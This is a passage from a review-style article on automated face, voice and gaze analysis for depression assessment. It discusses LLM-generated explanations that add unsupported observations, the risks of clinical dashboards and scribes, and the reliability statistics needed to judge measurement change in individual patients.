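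Leaving out the items is safer than guessing, but the scale then misses ways that depression shows in the body. On the form described earlier, a patient in a stupor would score four points lower because retardation is not rated. The depressed-mood item stayed in, even though it depends partly on how the patient looks and sounds. An agent that has only the transcript can detect that a patient reported sadness, but not that she looked sad while denying it.

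### Explanations written to fit a score

Other systems estimate a questionnaire score and explain it. *MLlm-DR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to do both for each PHQ item. GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote the training explanations by justifying the participant's true score from the transcript. The small model therefore learned to justify a score already given, which probably makes its prose persuasive but does not ensure that the reasons it writes are the reasons for its own estimates.

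The system also receives information from the voice and face, as embeddings rather than named indicators. A module condenses each channel's features into 32 lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the text. On E-DAIC, including the voice and face data lowered the average error from 3.78 to 3.41 points. With voice and face alone, agreement with the true scores was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect.

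Zhang and colleagues did not ask for explanations based on voice and face alone, because no large collection of recordings has labels detailed enough to train a model to write them. The training explanations came only from transcripts, so a patient's flat voice can change the score without appearing in the explanation. If an explanation does mention a flat voice, the model did not learn to write that from recordings paired with descriptions of the voice.

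Three assessors with mental-health backgrounds reviewed 100 of the explanations. They rejected 9% of those for CMDC, a Chinese set of 78 interviews, and 17% of those for E-DAIC. They judged whether they would have reached the same assessment or found it reasonable, not whether each statement matched the recording. Neither dataset releases its video, so the assessors could not have checked remarks about a patient's face.

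*HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) describes a system that saves every step of its analysis. It follows the indicator-to-text design, using the voice but no video. The system splits an interview into questions and answers and adds a written description of how the participant sounded. One language-model agent sorts the exchanges by PHQ-8 symptom, and four others score the symptoms, citing the exchanges they used. Another agent checks the scores for missing evidence, contradictions, and conflicts between words and voice, and can trigger one round of revision.

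The attached descriptions combine measurements of pitch, loudness and similar features with an estimate of how depressed the speaker is, which comes from a separate commercial model trained on questionnaire scores. The agents therefore receive an interpretation as if it were evidence about the voice, and an explanation that cites "vocal signs of depression" may only be repeating that model's estimate.

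The additions changed the classification of very few people. With both the voice descriptions and the audit, the system classified 45 of the 56 E-DAIC test participants correctly, compared with 44 without the voice descriptions and 43 without the audit. Chen and Peng's final version also adjusts the eight scores with a statistical model fitted to earlier participants, which raised accuracy from 80% to 84%. The saved trail does not change when the scores are adjusted, so a clinician could read a justification for a score of 2 beside a final score of 1.

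### Statements that nothing in the recording supports

The main failure in all of these systems is that they write fluent statements that nothing in the recording supports. Language models learn which words usually occur together, and clinical notes about depression often mention flat affect and poor eye contact. A model that has found hopelessness in a transcript can easily add "with limited eye contact", even if it received no video. A clinician is unlikely to notice the error, because they would expect to read this about a depressed patient.

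Some unsupported statements consist of a single word. In the example that Chen and Peng present in detail, the system gave a participant the maximum score of 3 for depressed mood, which means nearly every day. It cited two answers, in which the participant spoke of having hit rock bottom and of a diagnosis of depression, and described the evidence as "frequent and strong". The word "frequent" is unsupported, because the participant does not say in either answer, as quoted, how often the low mood occurs. The agent still marked the evidence as sufficient. The score matched the participant's questionnaire, so it would count as correct in a test of accuracy.

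The explanation can also contradict the score. Before Zhang and colleagues trained it, their base model wrote that a participant slept eight hours but still gave a 2 for sleep problems. A clinician can spot such a contradiction, but a wrong score is harder to spot when the explanation agrees with it.

Adding a model to check the output helps only if that model can access something the writing model could have got wrong. The auditing agent in HiMA-MDD uses the same transcript and voice descriptions as the agents it checks, so it can detect a score that lacks a quotation but not a mistake in the transcript. EDA's check is stronger because the model receives the original clip.

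Developers can test for invented observations by rerunning the system without the video, or with another patient's video. If "limited eye contact" still appears, the observation came from the words spoken in the interview. Developers can also require every sentence about behaviour in the finished summary to include the identifier of a stored record, and delete any sentence that doesn't. The clinician can then play the clip for each sentence that remains.

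A clip can support a statement about something that happened, such as a long pause or a tearful minute, but it is poor evidence that something was absent or rare. Reduced smiling, the most consistent facial finding in depression, is hard to support this way because no clip shows that a patient hardly smiled in sixteen minutes. EDA's cue for infrequent lip-corner lowering has the same problem, because most three-second stretches of ordinary conversation would probably qualify. To support a statement about absence, the summary has to give the count for the whole interview, the share of frames in which the software could measure the face, and the figure for the reference group.

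## What the clinician receives and how it is used

A smile count can reach the clinician as part of a number on a dial, a row in a list, a mark on a timeline or a phrase in a drafted note. The format determines how much of the result the clinician can check rather than take on trust.

### From a single score to a drafted note

The shortest report is a risk score. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, built a dashboard for psychologists that ends in a gauge running from 0 to 100. The software gives the patient a depression level from 0 to 4 and a level of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 0 to 2, then combines them:

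risk = 100 × (0.6 × depression level ÷ 4 + 0.4 × PTSD level ÷ 2)

A patient at depression level 2 with no PTSD scores 30, and one at level 1 for both conditions scores 35. The gauge would look almost the same for these two patients, though they may need different treatment. The clinician can compare the score with their own impression, but has to trust the model, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the labels the model learned from.

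A probability can be tested only across many patients. If the software is well calibrated, about 60% of people given a 60% probability of depression will be depressed. Cenacchi and colleagues adjusted their depression estimates, which reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 12.8 to 2.8 percentage points. They report this result for 338,123 cases, but these are repeated simulations of fewer than 200 people from E-DAIC.

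A list of indicators gives the clinician more to check. A clinician who reads "delay before answering: 1.7 seconds, up from 0.8" can replay a few answers and time them, but still has to trust the choice of reference group and the rules that turned frames into behaviours. SimClinician lets the clinician adjust some of those rules. Its face panel has sliders for the intensity threshold, the minimum duration and the gap limit, the three settings that changed the smile counts in the earlier ten-second example. The clinician can use them to see whether the smiles are still counted under a stricter rule. But a clinician who already suspects depression could raise the threshold until no smiles are counted, so the software should keep the original count beside any new one.

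A timeline linked to clips is easiest to check, because the clinician can click on a long pause and listen to it. But clinicians are unlikely to play the minutes that the software left unmarked. SimClinician also replaces the patient's video with an animated face that copies the measured smiles, brow movements, blinks and gaze. This protects the patient's privacy, but the animation contains only what OpenFace measured, so if OpenFace missed a faint smile, the clinician has no way to catch the error.

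In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Salient moment detection for depression prediction*, Papadopoulou (2025) tested whether people notice the same moments as a model. Seventeen people without clinical training watched thirty 8.5-second clips, half of which showed depressed people. They chose the most telling frame in each clip and described the face and voice. Their descriptions matched the moments the model chose when its classification was correct, but not when it was wrong. A clinician who plays a flagged clip and sees nothing unusual may therefore have good reason to doubt the flag. The method does not identify whether the face or the voice made the moment important, so the viewer has to guess what to look for.

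A drafted paragraph can go straight into the notes, but it is the hardest form of report to check because measurements, the patient's statements and guesses all read alike. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition for Clinical Interviews*, trained a system to write up a patient's history of depression, current PHQ-8 symptoms, possible causes and a plan of action. It writes all of this from the transcript and uses the face and voice only to predict severity. A clinician can check the symptoms against the transcript, but not the plan, which is a recommendation. The paragraph also omits any facial or vocal behaviour that may have changed the severity estimate.

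### SimSensei and MultiSense

More than a decade ago, researchers at the University of Southern California set out to give clinicians behavioural measurements through the SimSensei project, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (*SimSensei Kiosk*, 2014) wanted the measurements to complement questionnaires and show whether a patient had changed since the previous week or month. Ellie, an animated interviewer, talked with participants for 15 to 25 minutes while software called MultiSense tracked their face, head, gaze and voice.

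To choose what MultiSense should measure, the team read earlier studies, watched recordings of interviews between people, and asked experts, including clinicians, which behaviours they would use for a diagnosis. The team kept the behaviours that were both informative and practical to automate. It left out grooming, for example, which clinicians look at but the team considered too difficult to measure. The signals it chose included smile intensity, expressions such as joy, anger and disgust, head position, gaze direction and the share of time spent speaking.

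*A Demonstration of the Perception System in SimSensei*, by Stratou, Morency and colleagues, shows the live display next to Ellie, with the tracking drawn over the participant's camera image. Anyone watching could see when the tracking slipped off the face, which they could not tell from a finished list of numbers. The software could also produce summary statistics as soon as the interview ended.

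The same measurements also controlled some of Ellie's reactions. She nodded and copied participants' smiles, which complicates any smile count. If MultiSense detected a smile, Ellie might smile back and prompt another, but if it missed a faint one, she would not smile back. A small measurement error could therefore change the participant's behaviour.

The team recruited 351 people through Craigslist and flyers. A human interviewer spoke face to face with 120 of them, 140 talked to an Ellie controlled by hidden operators, and 91 talked to the fully automatic version. Average rapport scores were 74.4 with the human, 80.7 with the operated Ellie and 75.4 with the automatic one. In the automatic group, 88% agreed that they had been willing to share information, but only 28% agreed that Ellie was sensitive to their body language. These ratings suggest that people will talk openly to a virtual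 interviewer, but they don't show whether clinicians who receive the measurements make better decisions.

The project included a randomised comparison, but it tested only disclosure. According to MD+DI, a trade publication on medical devices, researchers randomly assigned 239 adults to be told either that the virtual human was automatic or that a person was controlling it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer answered personal questions more openly. *Clinical interviewing by a virtual human agent with automatic behavior analysis* (Rizzo, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with service members before and after a deployment to Afghanistan. They disclosed more PTSD symptoms to Ellie than on the military's official health form, and they showed fewer happy and more sad facial expressions after the deployment. Repeated interviews can also change how people behave, so the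 deployment may not explain all of the change in expressions.

Neither study tested how clinicians use the output. Carnegie Mellon University's *World Economic Forum Young Scientist*, a profile of MultiSense's lead developer Louis-Philippe Morency, describes doctors receiving the data as a more objective way to identify depression. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies presented SimSensei as an aid to a human provider, not a replacement. Both sources describe intended use, and output meant only as an aid can still mislead a clinician.

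### When the clinician disagrees with the software

SimClinician comes closer to clinical use, but it simulates the psychologists with computer programs. After the dashboard presents its evidence, the user can accept the suggested severity, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. Cenacchi and colleagues wrote rules that make this choice with some randomness, based on one of three attitudes: escalate when in doubt, avoid escalating without strong evidence, or wait for more information. They crossed these attitudes with four features of the dashboard and the setting: a number or coloured bands, explanations or none, a short or long time limit, and an extra confirmation step or none. This made 48 combinations, with 10,000 simulated cases in each.

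In the simulated decisions, accepting the suggestion took one click and rejecting it took an additional confirmation step, which raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. With this step switched on, the program turns a rejection into an acceptance whenever the rejection's probability falls below a set value. The increase therefore results from a rule the researchers wrote, and real psychologists might respond much less or not at all. The reported decision times also come from the program, since nearly all are below 139 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to read the gauge.

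Cenacchi and colleagues advise researchers to label such results as simulated and to run pilots with real clinicians, but they also describe the extra step as a guardrail that improves safety. Their results do not establish this, because they report how often the programs accepted suggestions and not how often the accepted suggestions were right. Suppose the software is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a clinician rejects 30 of its suggestions, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. If the extra step prevented two thirds of the rejections, among right and wrong suggestions alike, acceptance would rise from 70% to 90%, and the clinician would accept 10 of the 15 errors previously caught.

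The idea of adding a step comes from prescribing software. Cenacchi and colleagues cite work in which doctors prescribed inappropriately less often when they had to justify exceptions to a prescribing rule. Doctors have reason to follow such a rule, but a psychologist has no comparable reason to follow an estimate of depression from a face and voice, so rejecting the estimate should be as easy as accepting it.

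Their review of earlier research also explains why the same report could cause opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* leads people to rely on a machine's output despite contrary evidence, while doctors under time pressure may reject good advice to preserve their autonomy. Frequent interruptions cause *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians dismiss warnings without considering them. Behavioural indicators could easily cause alert fatigue. With 40 indicators and a 5% cut-off, as in the earlier example, a psychiatrist who saw 12 patients a day would receive about 24 flags a day by chance alone. After a week of these, the psychiatrist would probably dismiss a flag that mattered just as quickly.

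To measure over-reliance in practice, researchers would need to randomly assign real clinicians to see a recording with or without the report, and include some deliberately wrong reports. If every report were accurate, a clinician who accepted them all would appear to perform very well.

### Reading the report before meeting the patient

The order in which clinicians see the evidence also affects their judgement, because the first piece of information tends to pull later judgements towards it (*anchoring*). A summary of the current interview usually arrives too late to influence how the clinician conducts it, but a summary of an earlier recording, or of an automated interview before the visit, can influence the whole conversation.

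Correll (2026), in *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care*, describes patients talking to an avatar at home, correcting its summary and sending it ahead of the appointment. The clinician could then concentrate on the problems the patient reported and skip repeat questions about topics such as substance use or trauma if the patient had reported none. Correll is chief medical officer of a company developing an AI system to support psychiatric decisions. This approach would save time, but if a patient hid heavy drinking from the avatar, the clinician might never ask about it. Correll proposes flagging inconsistent answers for a full interview, but this would not catch a patient who hid the drinking consistently.

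Letting patients correct the summary works better for medical history than for behaviour. A patient can point out a wrongly recorded hospital admission, but few people know how often they smile or how long they pause.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) describes a similar tool in development, PhippsBot, which questions patients by text chat and writes a report for the psychiatrist to read before the first interview. PhippsBot uses only text, so it cannot anchor the psychiatrist's judgement of the patient's face or voice, but a tool that added video could. If a psychiatrist reads "reduced smiling" and then scores depressed mood on the Hamilton scale, part of the score may come from the software, so the score can no longer serve as an independent check on the indicator.

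The simplest way for clinicians to keep the behavioural report from influencing their own judgement is to write down their observations and scores before opening it. However, if the report then describes long delays before the patient's answers that the clinician did not notice, the patient may already have gone home, and the clinician cannot ask about them until the next visit. Clinicians could avoid most of this problem by reading the history before the interview and the behavioural indicators just before the patient leaves, provided the software finishes in time.

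Clinicians may also write less about symptoms that a score seems to cover. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* cites earlier work in which use of the PHQ-9 was associated with less documentation of depressive symptoms. If behavioural reports had the same effect, the notes would contain fewer of the clinician's own observations, and later readers would have little to compare with the software's findings.

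### Notes drafted from speech

Far more clinicians already use *ambient scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Clinicians across Johns Hopkins Medicine have used such tools for more than a year. Roy Adams, who is studying how they affect the documentation of mental health symptoms there, says "we just don't have an evidence base" for assuming that they leave care unchanged or improve it. Most scribes receive only sound, which limits their use in the mental status examination because clinicians judge affect and motor activity largely by looking.

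*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one program at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Nurses, psychiatric residents and volunteers played the patients in six admission interviews. A phone recorded the interviews, speech-recognition software transcribed them, and GPT-4 condensed the transcripts and filled in a template. The researchers compared the program's notes and the interviewers' notes with the audio recordings, item by item. One of the four researchers works for the company that develops the program.

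The interviewers' notes were right on 94% of items and the program's on 78%. Both were right on every family history item. For psychopathology, the part of the note closest to the mental status examination, the interviewers' notes scored 96% and the program's 74%.

The researchers print two examples of that part, and in both the program wrote that the patient's affect was blunted and psychomotor activity slowed. The interviewers, who had seen the patients, recorded normal psychomotor activity in both. They also described depressed mood, less emotional fluctuation and slightly slowed thinking, so the program may have reported slowed thinking as slowed movement. It may also have added phrases common in notes about depression, which is more likely given the identical wording for two people. The reference came from the audio too, so it is a poor guide to how the patients moved.

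Scribes' transcription errors can also suggest symptoms a patient does not have. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a test of concentration, but the transcript omitted the last two letters. Interviewers made mistakes too. One wrote that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, while the program correctly recorded that she had not. The program can help with tests like this because the evidence is in the patient's words.

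*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups in Dubai with eight psychiatrists and four people trained to play patients. The participants had just taken part in simulated consultations, some with typed notes and some with a scribe. One psychiatrist said the scribe had recorded affect as "euphoric" when it was not. Another estimated that the software did 90% of the work and left 10% for editing. A clinician editing that lightly can easily leave in a plausible but wrong phrase about affect.

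When a psychiatrist had not asked about forensic history, the draft produced with the Dubai template marked it as not assessed. A scribe without a camera could do the same for affect, eye contact and psychomotor activity, and leave those fields for the clinician to complete.

A scribe that does not observe the patient may still help the clinician to do so. One simulated patient, playing someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, picked at a dress. The participant said that psychiatrists using the scribe noticed this the first time, while those who were typing took longer. This is one person's impression, and the participant could see who was typing. But a clinician who does not have to type has more time to watch the patient, which is necessary for the parts of the note that record observed behaviour.

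### One interview, two reports

Suppose the 70-year-old man from the earlier example comes for his fourth visit, which lasts 25 minutes. All the figures are invented. A report that overclaims might read:

> Patient presents with flat affect consistent with major depression. Marked psychomotor slowing noted. Depression risk: 78% (high).

A checkable report on the same recording might read:

> The patient smiled less than half as often as at his last three visits and took about twice as long to begin answering. The software could not measure his face for 5 of the 25 minutes.

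| Behaviour | Today | Last three visits | 200 men of similar age | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles per minute | 0.9 (18 smiles in 20 measurable minutes) | 1.9, 2.2, 1.9 | 54 smiled less often | 14 smiles from 00:40 to 05:10, none from 05:10 to 12:10, 4 after 17:10 |
| Typical delay before answering | 1.7 seconds (24 answers) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 22 took longer | Longest delays at 06:12, 10:48 and 19:30 |

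> The interview was recorded in the same room with the same camera and microphones as before, but with a different interviewer. The software did not find his face from 12:10 to 17:10. Four of the six indicators chosen before the interview were within the range of his last three visits. Other possible explanations are a sedating drug started nine days ago (medication record), the new interviewer, the topics discussed, or an illness that slows movement, such as Parkinson's disease.

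"Flat affect" describes a patient's whole emotional expression, and a smile count covers only a small part of it. The phrase also doesn't fit the time stamps, which show that this man smiled 14 times in the first five minutes, so his face could respond. The question for the clinician is what the conversation turned to at 05:10.

The phrase "consistent with major depression" can mislead because it rules out almost nothing. The same behaviour is also consistent with sedation, Parkinson's disease or a reserved temperament. The checkable report lists some alternative explanations, which the clinician can investigate by looking at when the drug was started, examining the patient for stiffness and tremor, or asking whether he felt less at ease with the new interviewer.

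The word "marked" suggests a large difference but doesn't specify the amount or the comparison. The table gives the amount and two comparisons, which differ for smiling. The patient's rate is within the usual range for his age but well below his own earlier rate. The table also shows that the only evidence for slowing is a longer delay before answering.

The smile rate excludes the five minutes when the software could not track the patient's face, and the report gives their exact time. The clinician, who was in the room, may remember him crying then. If so, the table is missing the most important behaviour in the interview, and the clinician should record it in the notes.

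The checkable version has no risk score, because the clinician could not trace a figure of 78% to anything in the recording. It is long, and a busy clinician may read only the opening lines, so these contain both the main changes and the main gap in the data.

The word "noted" also leaves unclear who made the observation. Once a psychiatrist signs the first report, the next doctor will read "marked psychomotor slowing noted" as something the psychiatrist saw. A program that later summarises the patient's record could repeat it as an established finding, years after the recording has become unavailable.

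## How repeatable and accurate the measurements are

The report on the 70-year-old man compared his smile rate with his rates at earlier visits. A change between visits matters to a clinician only if it is larger than the measurement error. Software can produce a different result from a trained person watching the same video, and its results can change with a new camera or a software update. The man may also smile more on one day than another for no medical reason. These errors arise whether or not smiling is related to depression.

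### Measures of agreement

*Kappa* expresses how often two people agree on a yes-or-no judgement, beyond what they would manage by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark smiles in 10 of 100 short clips, but only 5 of those clips are the same. They agree on 90 clips, 5 that both marked and 85 that neither marked. Two people marking 10 clips each at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the first coder is right, the second has an F1 score of 0.50.

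For scores on a scale, researchers use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

If smile rates differ between people with a variance of 0.7 and the error variance is 0.3, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.70. *Smartphone tests quantify lower extremities dysfunction in multiple sclerosis* gives the usual labels for ICCs as poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. Comparing two coders on the same video measures agreement between coders, while comparing two recordings of the same unchanged people measures *test–retest reliability*.

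One common form of the ICC ignores a constant offset, so two cameras could have a perfect ICC even if one always gave half a smile a minute more. To compare devices or programs, researchers therefore also compute *limits of agreement*:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If a laptop records an average of 0.3 more smiles a minute than a phone, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the limits of agreement are about −0.5 and 1.1. For about 95% of patients, the laptop's result would be between 0.5 smiles a minute lower and 1.1 higher than the phone's.

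### Action units against trained coders

Expert coders agree closely when the video is good. *FERA 2017* (2017), which describes a facial analysis competition, reports an average ICC of 0.85 between two certified coders rating the intensity of action units. Coders' average correlation on whether an action unit was present was 0.91, using a measure that would give 0.44 in the smile example. Real patients are harder to code, and in *Facial Action Unit Detection on ICU Data for Pain Assessment* (2020), three trained annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.48 on images of patients in surgical intensive care.

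Software does considerably worse than the experts. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hugging Rain Man*, had two certified coders mark about 10,000 frames of seven autistic children, then ran two free programs, OpenFace 2.0 and Py-Feat, on the same frames. These are the ICCs for the six action units that recur in depression research:

| Action unit | Expert A and expert B | Expert A and OpenFace | Expert A and Py-Feat |
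|---|---|---|---|
| 4, brow lowerer | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 6, cheek raiser | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 12, lip corner puller | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 14, dimpler | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 15, lip corner depressor | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 17, chin raiser | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Developers train these programs mainly on adult faces, so the figures are probably lower than they would be for a typical adult patient. But the programs' ranking is similar for adults in conversation. Namba, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, compared OpenFace, FaceReader 7 and a third program, AFAR, with frame-by-frame human coding of the same videos. The table gives each program's average AUC for telling frames with a movement from frames without it.

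| Videos | OpenFace | AFAR | FaceReader 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed expressions, 9 young adults | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 30 YouTube clips | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Conversations among strangers, 96 adults | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Action unit 12 was the only one that all three programs detected well (AUC above 0.80) in the conversations, which are the closest to a clinical interview. OpenFace and AFAR scored higher on posed faces than on conversations, but with so few action units to compare, the differences were not statistically significant. FaceReader was weakest on posed video. However, Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, had found moderate agreement between the same version of FaceReader and human coding of standardised expressions, so the accuracy of even a single version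 of a program can vary between tests.

Namba and colleagues also found that OpenFace and AFAR linked action unit 14 with action units 6, 10 and 12 more strongly than the human coders did. When a person smiles, the software may therefore record dimpling that a coder would not. This could explain part of the conflicting evidence on action unit 14. The melancholic patients who dimpled less during comedy were measured with OpenFace, so that result may partly be a second measurement of their reduced smiling.

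Newer detectors are more accurate, but not by enough to remove the problem. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.53 for version 2.0 on two standard video collections, and 0.56 to 0.62 for version 3.0, depending on the training method. An F1 of 0.50 matches the score of the two coders who agreed on only half of the smiles they each marked. Both versions were trained on material from these same collections, so accuracy on a clinic's own recordings is likely to be lower. *Discrete Facial Encoding* (2025) reports an average F1 of around 0.7 for the best detectors, but says it often drops considerably on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Generalizable and Fair Facial Action Unit Detection* (2024) lists differences in cameras, surroundings and faces among the causes.

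*Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* compared software with electrode recordings of people's facial muscles as they reacted to other faces, rather than with human coding. FaceReader 9 and Py-Feat detected smiles with F1 scores above 0.6, but captured at most about a quarter of the variance in muscle activity. These reactions are faint, so a broad smile in an interview should be easier to detect.

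### Gaze and head angles

Hu and colleagues also tested gaze estimates on two image collections with known gaze directions. On images of people using laptops in everyday settings, OpenFace 2.0 was wrong by 9.1 degrees on average, and the most accurate form of version 3.0 was wrong by 2.6 degrees. On images of people facing in any direction, the errors were 26.7 degrees for version 2.0 and 10.6 degrees for version 3.0.

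An average error of 9 degrees is large for a video call. In the earlier laptop example, looking at the clinician's eyes on the screen meant looking about 9 degrees below the lens, so the error is as large as the difference between looking at the eyes and looking at the lens. L2CS-Net, the program Kayış and colleagues used, had errors of 3.9 and 10.4 degrees on the same two collections. Their central zone extended 10 degrees to each side. An error of 4 degrees would mainly misclassify glances near the edge of that zone, but an error of 10 degrees could also misclassify many looks straight at the clinician.

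Errors that vary randomly from frame to frame largely cancel over a long interview, but fixed errors remain. For example, the software might always place one patient's gaze 4 degrees too low because of their glasses. Fixed errors can average out across a group of patients, so Scherer and colleagues could still detect a difference of about 5 degrees between distressed people and others. In a single patient, a difference of that size could be entirely measurement error.

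Software computes head angles from facial landmarks, so errors in the landmarks cause errors in the angles. Hu and colleagues do not report head angles, but they found that the average landmark error on one set of photographs fell from 5.2% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes in version 2.0 to 2.9% in version 3.0. On an adult face, that is a fall from roughly 5 millimetres to 2.5. A constant error in pitch would make a patient seem to hang their head, but would not change the measured speed or amplitude of head movement.

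### The voice on different devices and days

Average pitch is the most robust voice measurement. *Low-cost contact microphones for bedside voice assessment* found no significant effect of the device or of hospital noise on the pitch of held vowels. However, one sensor raised the harmonics-to-noise ratio about as much as a deliberately breathy voice lowered it (0.30 against 0.29 in the same statistical model). Replacing a clinic's microphone could therefore hide a real change in a patient's voice or create a false one.

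In the voicemail comparison, shimmer more than doubled. *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones* recorded 45 healthy men on a phone and a studio microphone at the same moment in an echo-free room, so neither illness nor background noise can explain the increase. Even pitch measurements can be unreliable on some devices. *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts* found highly variable pitch tracking on an iPad placed 45 cm away. The researchers tested only one unit of each model and caution that other tablets may behave differently.

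There is less evidence on how the same voice varies over days. Cantor-Cutiva, Castillo-Allendes and Hunter (2025), in *Exploring Agreement in Voice Acoustic Parameters*, recorded one person for seven weeks with a microphone and a neck sensor. The two devices gave similar averages for pitch, pitch variability and the alpha ratio, but the alpha ratio changed with the type of speech and the time of the recording. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) cannot be calculated from this study because it requires variance between people.

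*Reliability, validity, and correlates of an AI voice emotion recognition app* tested nurses twice and found ICCs of 0.73 for fear, 0.76 for anger, 0.78 for happiness and 0.80 for sadness. These emotion scores are derived less directly from the audio than pitch or pauses are. The last three ICCs count as "good", which means the app ranks people within a group fairly consistently, but a change in one person's score may still be measurement error, as the sadness score below shows.

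### The same face months later

Bertrand and colleagues' reliability of 0.97 to 0.99 came from comparing different parts of the same interview. Agreement across months is much lower. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* (Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller, 2024) used automated coding to score how expressive 1,315 people were in video calls. Two scores for the same person correlated at 0.74 and 0.59 across different conversation partners, but at only 0.55 and 0.36 across calls at least four months apart.

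Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that expressivity is a stable trait, which is fair for a study of personality, but a clinician following one patient needs more stability than they found. Some of the variation over four months must reflect real change in people's lives and moods, so the correlations probably understate the software's reliability. Even so, a clinician comparing two measurements cannot tell real change from error.

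### How well people agree

The benchmark for clinical use is how well clinicians agree about affect and psychomotor change, but the evidence on this is indirect. In Lenz and colleagues' study, pairs of clinicians would have differed on 35.5% of ratings after watching the same videos. That figure covers all 100 signs and symptoms, many of which depend on what the patient says.

People can agree much more closely with training. In *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, two researchers coded 14 behaviours in video-call interviews after developing detailed instructions and practising on four videos. Their agreement (ICC) ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. Clinicians who write "slowed" in their notes have usually had no such practice, so they probably agree less on that word.

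Software is more consistent than people, since the same version run on the same file will normally give the same number every time. That number can still be wrong. For example, a program that misses every faint smile will miss the same ones each time.

### How large a change one patient must show

Suppose the 70-year-old man smiles 2.0 times a minute at his next visit, up from 0.9. For illustration, take a standard deviation of 1.0 smile a minute between people and a test–retest reliability of 0.70. The *standard error of measurement*, the typical error in one recording, is:

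standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 1.0 × √0.30 = 0.55

Both visits contain this error, so the smallest change that stands out from noise with 95% confidence is:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error = 1.5

His rate rose by 1.1. If nothing about him had changed, two recordings would still differ by at least that much about 16% of the time, so the rise is compatible with recovery but is not enough on its own to show it.

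Averaging several recordings at each stage of treatment shrinks the error by the square root of their number:

| Recordings at each stage | Standard error | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

With two recordings before treatment and two after, a rise of 1.1 would just be detectable. The man's earlier fall, from an average of 2.0 over three visits to 0.9 on one day, was also 1.1, but the smallest detectable change with three recordings on one side and one on the other is 1.24. The fall could therefore be noise, even if a report says he smiled "less than half as often". Recording him again the following week would be a better response than changing his treatment.

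A reliability of 0.70 may also be too high. At 0.55, the higher of Kavanagh and colleagues' four-month figures, the smallest detectable change between two single recordings would be 1.9 smiles a minute. The problem is worse for the voice app, whose sadness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.10 and an ICC of 0.80, giving a smallest detectable change of about 0.12. The nurses' average score was also 0.12, so a typical nurse's score would have to double before anyone could be confident that it had risen.

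This problem affects studies of groups less, because error averages out over patients as well as over recordings. With 50 patients like this man, the error in their average change would be about 0.11 smiles a minute. A treatment study can therefore find a highly significant average increase in smiling that nobody could detect reliably in any one participant.

Averaging several recordings reduces only the errors that differ between them. It doesn't correct for a bad day if all the recordings were made that day, or for a camera that was too low in all of them. It also doesn't correct for a software update. If a clinic moved from OpenFace 2.0 to 3.0 halfway through a patient's treatment, the results could change even if the patient hadn't. If the clinic has kept the patient's recordings, it can avoid this by running them all through the same version.

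### Errors that differ between groups of people

The average error hides large differences between people. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* tested emotion software on photographs whose expressions all human raters had agreed on. FaceReader classified 100% of the white faces correctly but only 85% of the East Asian ones. DeepFace, a free alternative, classified 87% and 71% correctly. The photographs came from different collections, so differences in lighting or posing may explain part of the gap. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found that models more often predicted negative emotions for people with darker skin, even when they were smiling or had a neutral expression, an error that would look like a symptom in a depression report.

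A University of Pittsburgh dissertation, *Multimodal Depression Detection in Mother-Child Interactions and Patient-Clinician Interviews*, examined such errors in the classification of depression. One of its models used named features of the face, head, voice and language with a conventional classifier. When mothers discussed problems with their children, this model wrongly classified significantly more non-white than white participants as depressed, and significantly more white than non-white participants as not depressed. In interviews between patients and clinicians, the differences were only nominal, but all of those patients came from a depression treatment trial, so there may have been few healthy people to misclassify. A transformer, a type of neural network, was about as accurate and less biased. The dissertation's summary does not establish whether the errors began in the measurements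 or in what the classifier learned from them.

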